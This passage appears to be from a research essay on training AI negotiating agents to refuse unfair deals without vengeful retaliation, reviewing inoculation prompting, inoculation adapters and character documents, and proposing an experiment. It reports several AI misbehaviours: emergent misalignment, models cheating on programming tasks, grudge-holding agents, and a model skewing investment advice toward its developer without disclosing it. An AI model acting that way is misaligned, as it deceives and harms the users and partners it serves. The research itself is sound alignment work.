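This is a particular worry for a negotiating agent, because a company that deploys one may well tell it never to take revenge on suppliers. If the developer trained the agent with an instruction about taking revenge, the company's warning might set off the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

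### Stratified inoculation

Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method, stratified inoculation prompting, shows the model directly that it should keep the wanted trait when nobody asks for the unwanted one. The developer picks a small set of examples that are clearly free of the unwanted trait. In the main experiments, these examples were 5% of the data and were repeated until they made up a quarter of the training. They appear under many prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated facts, and requests for the opposite of the unwanted trait. All other examples get the usual inoculation instruction.

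The researchers tested six pairs of traits, each on one of five models. The table gives average scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores for the unwanted trait come from prompts with no request for it.

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Wanted: ordinary inoculation | Wanted: stratified | Unwanted: ordinary inoculation | Unwanted: stratified | Unwanted: all-clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself / sycophancy | 94 | 95 | 51 | 25 | 21 |
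| French / capitals | 53 | 71 | 31 | 5 | 3 |
| Stating confidence / poetic style | 68 | 81 | 21 | 14 | 17 |
| History / dangerous sports advice | 77 | 83 | 63 | 32 | 30 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 88 | 80 | 79 | 29 | 4 |
| Conditional advice / dangerous medical advice | 83 | 90 | 73 | 30 | 20 |

The stratified method suppressed the unwanted trait better every time. It also reduced emergent misalignment in all three harmful-advice setups, for example from 29% to 11% for medical advice. The remaining trade-off was clearest in the financial setup, where the model lost some of the wanted trait and its score for harmful advice was still seven times as high as with clean data.

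A simpler alternative is to train repeatedly on the clean 5%. On average, this suppressed the unwanted trait more than the stratified method did, but it kept less of the wanted one. It also damaged the financial model so badly that 287 of its 600 test responses were unusable.

Mistakenly counting bad examples as clean made the unwanted trait considerably more common, but the opposite mistake made little difference. A developer who isn't sure whether a penalty was vengeful should therefore leave it out of the clean set.

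The model can still show the unwanted trait on request. In the French setup, repeating the training instruction brought capitals back to a score of 91. Replacing some of the bad examples under that instruction with clean ones weakened the instruction's effect roughly in proportion, so replacing half of the examples removed about half of the effect.

### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. They train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the mixed examples. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less towards it. Finally, they remove the first adapter and deploy the model with only the second.

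The adapter also works when a model can't or won't follow an instruction to misbehave. Safety-trained models refuse to produce hate speech, for example, and asking for it during training failed to inoculate one of them, but the adapter succeeded. A polite model might also refuse to act vengefully when asked, so the adapter could have an advantage here.

Riché and colleagues compared three versions of the adapter with other methods in nine setups. The plain version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. The other two versions, which let the model learn how strongly to apply the first adapter at each point in the text, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less.

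A similar trade-off appeared in how easily the unwanted trait came back. In three setups, prompts resembling the instruction revived it after ordinary inoculation. In those setups, the researchers found no such effect with the plain adapter but some with the more flexible versions, especially the one that kept the most of the wanted trait. The averages across all nine setups are too uncertain to show how much better adapters are than the best alternatives.

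A random adapter had almost no effect, so the method depends on what the adapter has learned. But its training examples can come from a completely different subject. A developer might therefore train one adapter on acts of revenge in general and use it with many kinds of negotiation data.

### An experiment on firmness and revenge

None of these experiments includes retaliation. The closest trait they cover is sycophancy, but suppressing sycophancy makes a model less accommodating, while suppressing revenge could make it more accommodating. Existing methods are enough to run an experiment on retaliation.

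1. Write about 5,000 conversations and games in which a partner cheats or makes an unfair demand. In 95% of them, the agent refuses or stops cooperating and then also takes revenge, for example by paying to destroy the partner's earnings. In the other 5%, it only refuses. Add examples with honest partners, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everyone.
2. Train copies of one model in different ways: on the examples as they are, with ordinary inoculation, with the stratified method, and with an adapter. The instruction could be "When someone cheats you, make them suffer for it, even if you gain nothing."
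3. Train two further copies for comparison, one on refusals without revenge and one with an irrelevant sentence in place of the instruction.
4. Remove the instructions and the inoculation adapter, then measure exploitability and excess harm separately.

The experimenters could measure exploitability by training an exploiter against each finished model, as Piche and colleagues did, and comparing the exploiter's earnings with an honest partner's. Testing first against the 240 classical strategies that Singh and colleagues used would take less compute. Excess harm is how much more a partner loses against the model than it would lose by making the same moves against a firm agent such as tit-for-tat.

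Suppose a partner defects in the first of ten rounds and cooperates from then on. An honest partner would have earned 30 points. Each point spent on a penalty takes 3 points from the partner.

| Agent | Partner's points | Partner's gain from defecting | Excess harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 32 | +2 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29 | −1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat, plus 2 points spent on a penalty | 23 | −7 | 6 |
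| Grim trigger | 5 | −25 | 24 |

Evaluating the training requires measuring both harm and exploitability, because an agent that always cooperates would score as well as tit-for-tat on harm alone, and grim trigger would score as well on exploitability alone. The training has worked if exploiters gain nothing and excess harm is close to zero. The tests of motive described earlier could then show whether the agent still gives up reward to cause harm that can't deter anyone.

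### What could make it fail

Refusing bad deals and taking revenge are harder to separate than writing in Spanish and writing in capitals. Instructing a model to be vengeful during training would probably make it refuse bad deals too, because vengeful people do. Training would then teach the model little of either behaviour, and it would be easy to exploit once the instruction was removed.

The experimenters could check for this before training. If the agent refuses in 95% of the written disputes and the instruction alone makes the untrained model refuse in 90%, the model has very little refusal left to learn. The method has a much better chance of working if the instruction produces refusal in only 40% but revenge almost every time. The wording suggested above asks for harm that gains nothing, in the hope of bringing out revenge without changing how often the model refuses.

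Suppressing a bad response doesn't guarantee a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained with inoculation prompting rarely gave the right answer when a user made a false claim, even though the method is good at suppressing unwanted behaviour. A negotiating agent might similarly stop taking revenge without learning to turn down an exploitative deal. The clean examples in the stratified method should help, since they show refusal without revenge.

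The hardest problem may be that prompts similar to the training instruction tend to revive the trait. Capitals have nothing to do with most requests, so an inoculated model rarely gets a prompt that could revive them. But an agent needs to be firm when someone has cheated it, and every such situation resembles an instruction about how to treat cheats. The clean examples should therefore include many prompts about cheating. The experimenters should test on prompts they didn't use in training, including ones that forbid revenge.

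Sorting the examples also takes judgement. A heavy penalty can be necessary when most cheating goes unnoticed, so the person labelling an example has to know the odds of detection. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested only random sorting errors, and a labeller who consistently mistook polite revenge for firmness could do more damage than random errors do.

Finally, success with written examples might not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data, because telling it to be vengeful would make it try vengeful moves more often. Riché and colleagues describe a variant called recontextualization that may avoid this. The model acts under a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, then trains on those actions under a prompt that encourages the behaviour.

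Another untested idea is to explain harsh behaviour as consistent with a decent character. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2026), in *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, suggest writing a separate instruction for each training example that makes the response more likely, assuming the model's existing personality. In a competitive game, the instruction might say that both players have agreed to play hard and will shake hands afterwards. The model could then learn to win without adopting a hostile character.

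### Character documents

Some developers also write down how they want their models to behave and use the text in training. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 describes something close to firmness. Claude may set boundaries when people insult or abuse it, and some versions can end an abusive conversation. It should resist attempts to change its values through role-play or persistent pressure. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It can be suspicious of agents that act with ill intent, but Anthropic hopes it will be patient with the mistakes of people and other AI systems.

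The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treat manipulation mainly as a question of whose instructions a model should follow. A model shouldn't let a user's threats, moral appeals or clever arguments override OpenAI's rules, and by default it should treat messages from other agents as information rather than instructions it must follow. The spec covers mistreatment of the model itself in much less detail.

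Both documents help an agent decide when to say no, but they offer little guidance on how severe a response should be or how long it should last. An agent cheated on one delivery could follow either document and still not know whether to cancel the next order or the whole contract.

It is also unclear how much such documents change what models do. Anthropic's constitution says Claude shouldn't give Anthropic's interests special weight when it advises people. But *Value Leakage*, a 2026 study listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a test in which a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose the influence.

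Written descriptions of good behaviour may also give little protection against later training. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compares two models whose early training was designed to encourage aligned behaviour with a third that had no such training. After training that causes emergent misalignment, all three gave misaligned answers 6.6–7.3% of the time without inoculation and 0.2–0.3% of the time with strong inoculation. Jose and Stastny's synthetic documents didn't prevent misalignment either.

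Direct instructions have worked better. In the contracting experiment by Sajja and colleagues, models cheated honest partners far less often when their prompt included a rule against breaking a contract first. But such a rule works only if whoever deploys the agent includes it.

Warncke suggests testing whether training on a described character can overcome habits from reinforcement learning. Researchers would take a model that cheats on programming tasks, train it to have an honest character using examples in one programming language or none at all, and check whether it still cheats in other languages. They could test retaliation the same way, by taking an agent that has learned to hold grudges in repeated games, training it on a description of a firm but forgiving character that includes no games, and counting how many rounds it takes to forgive a partner who defected once.
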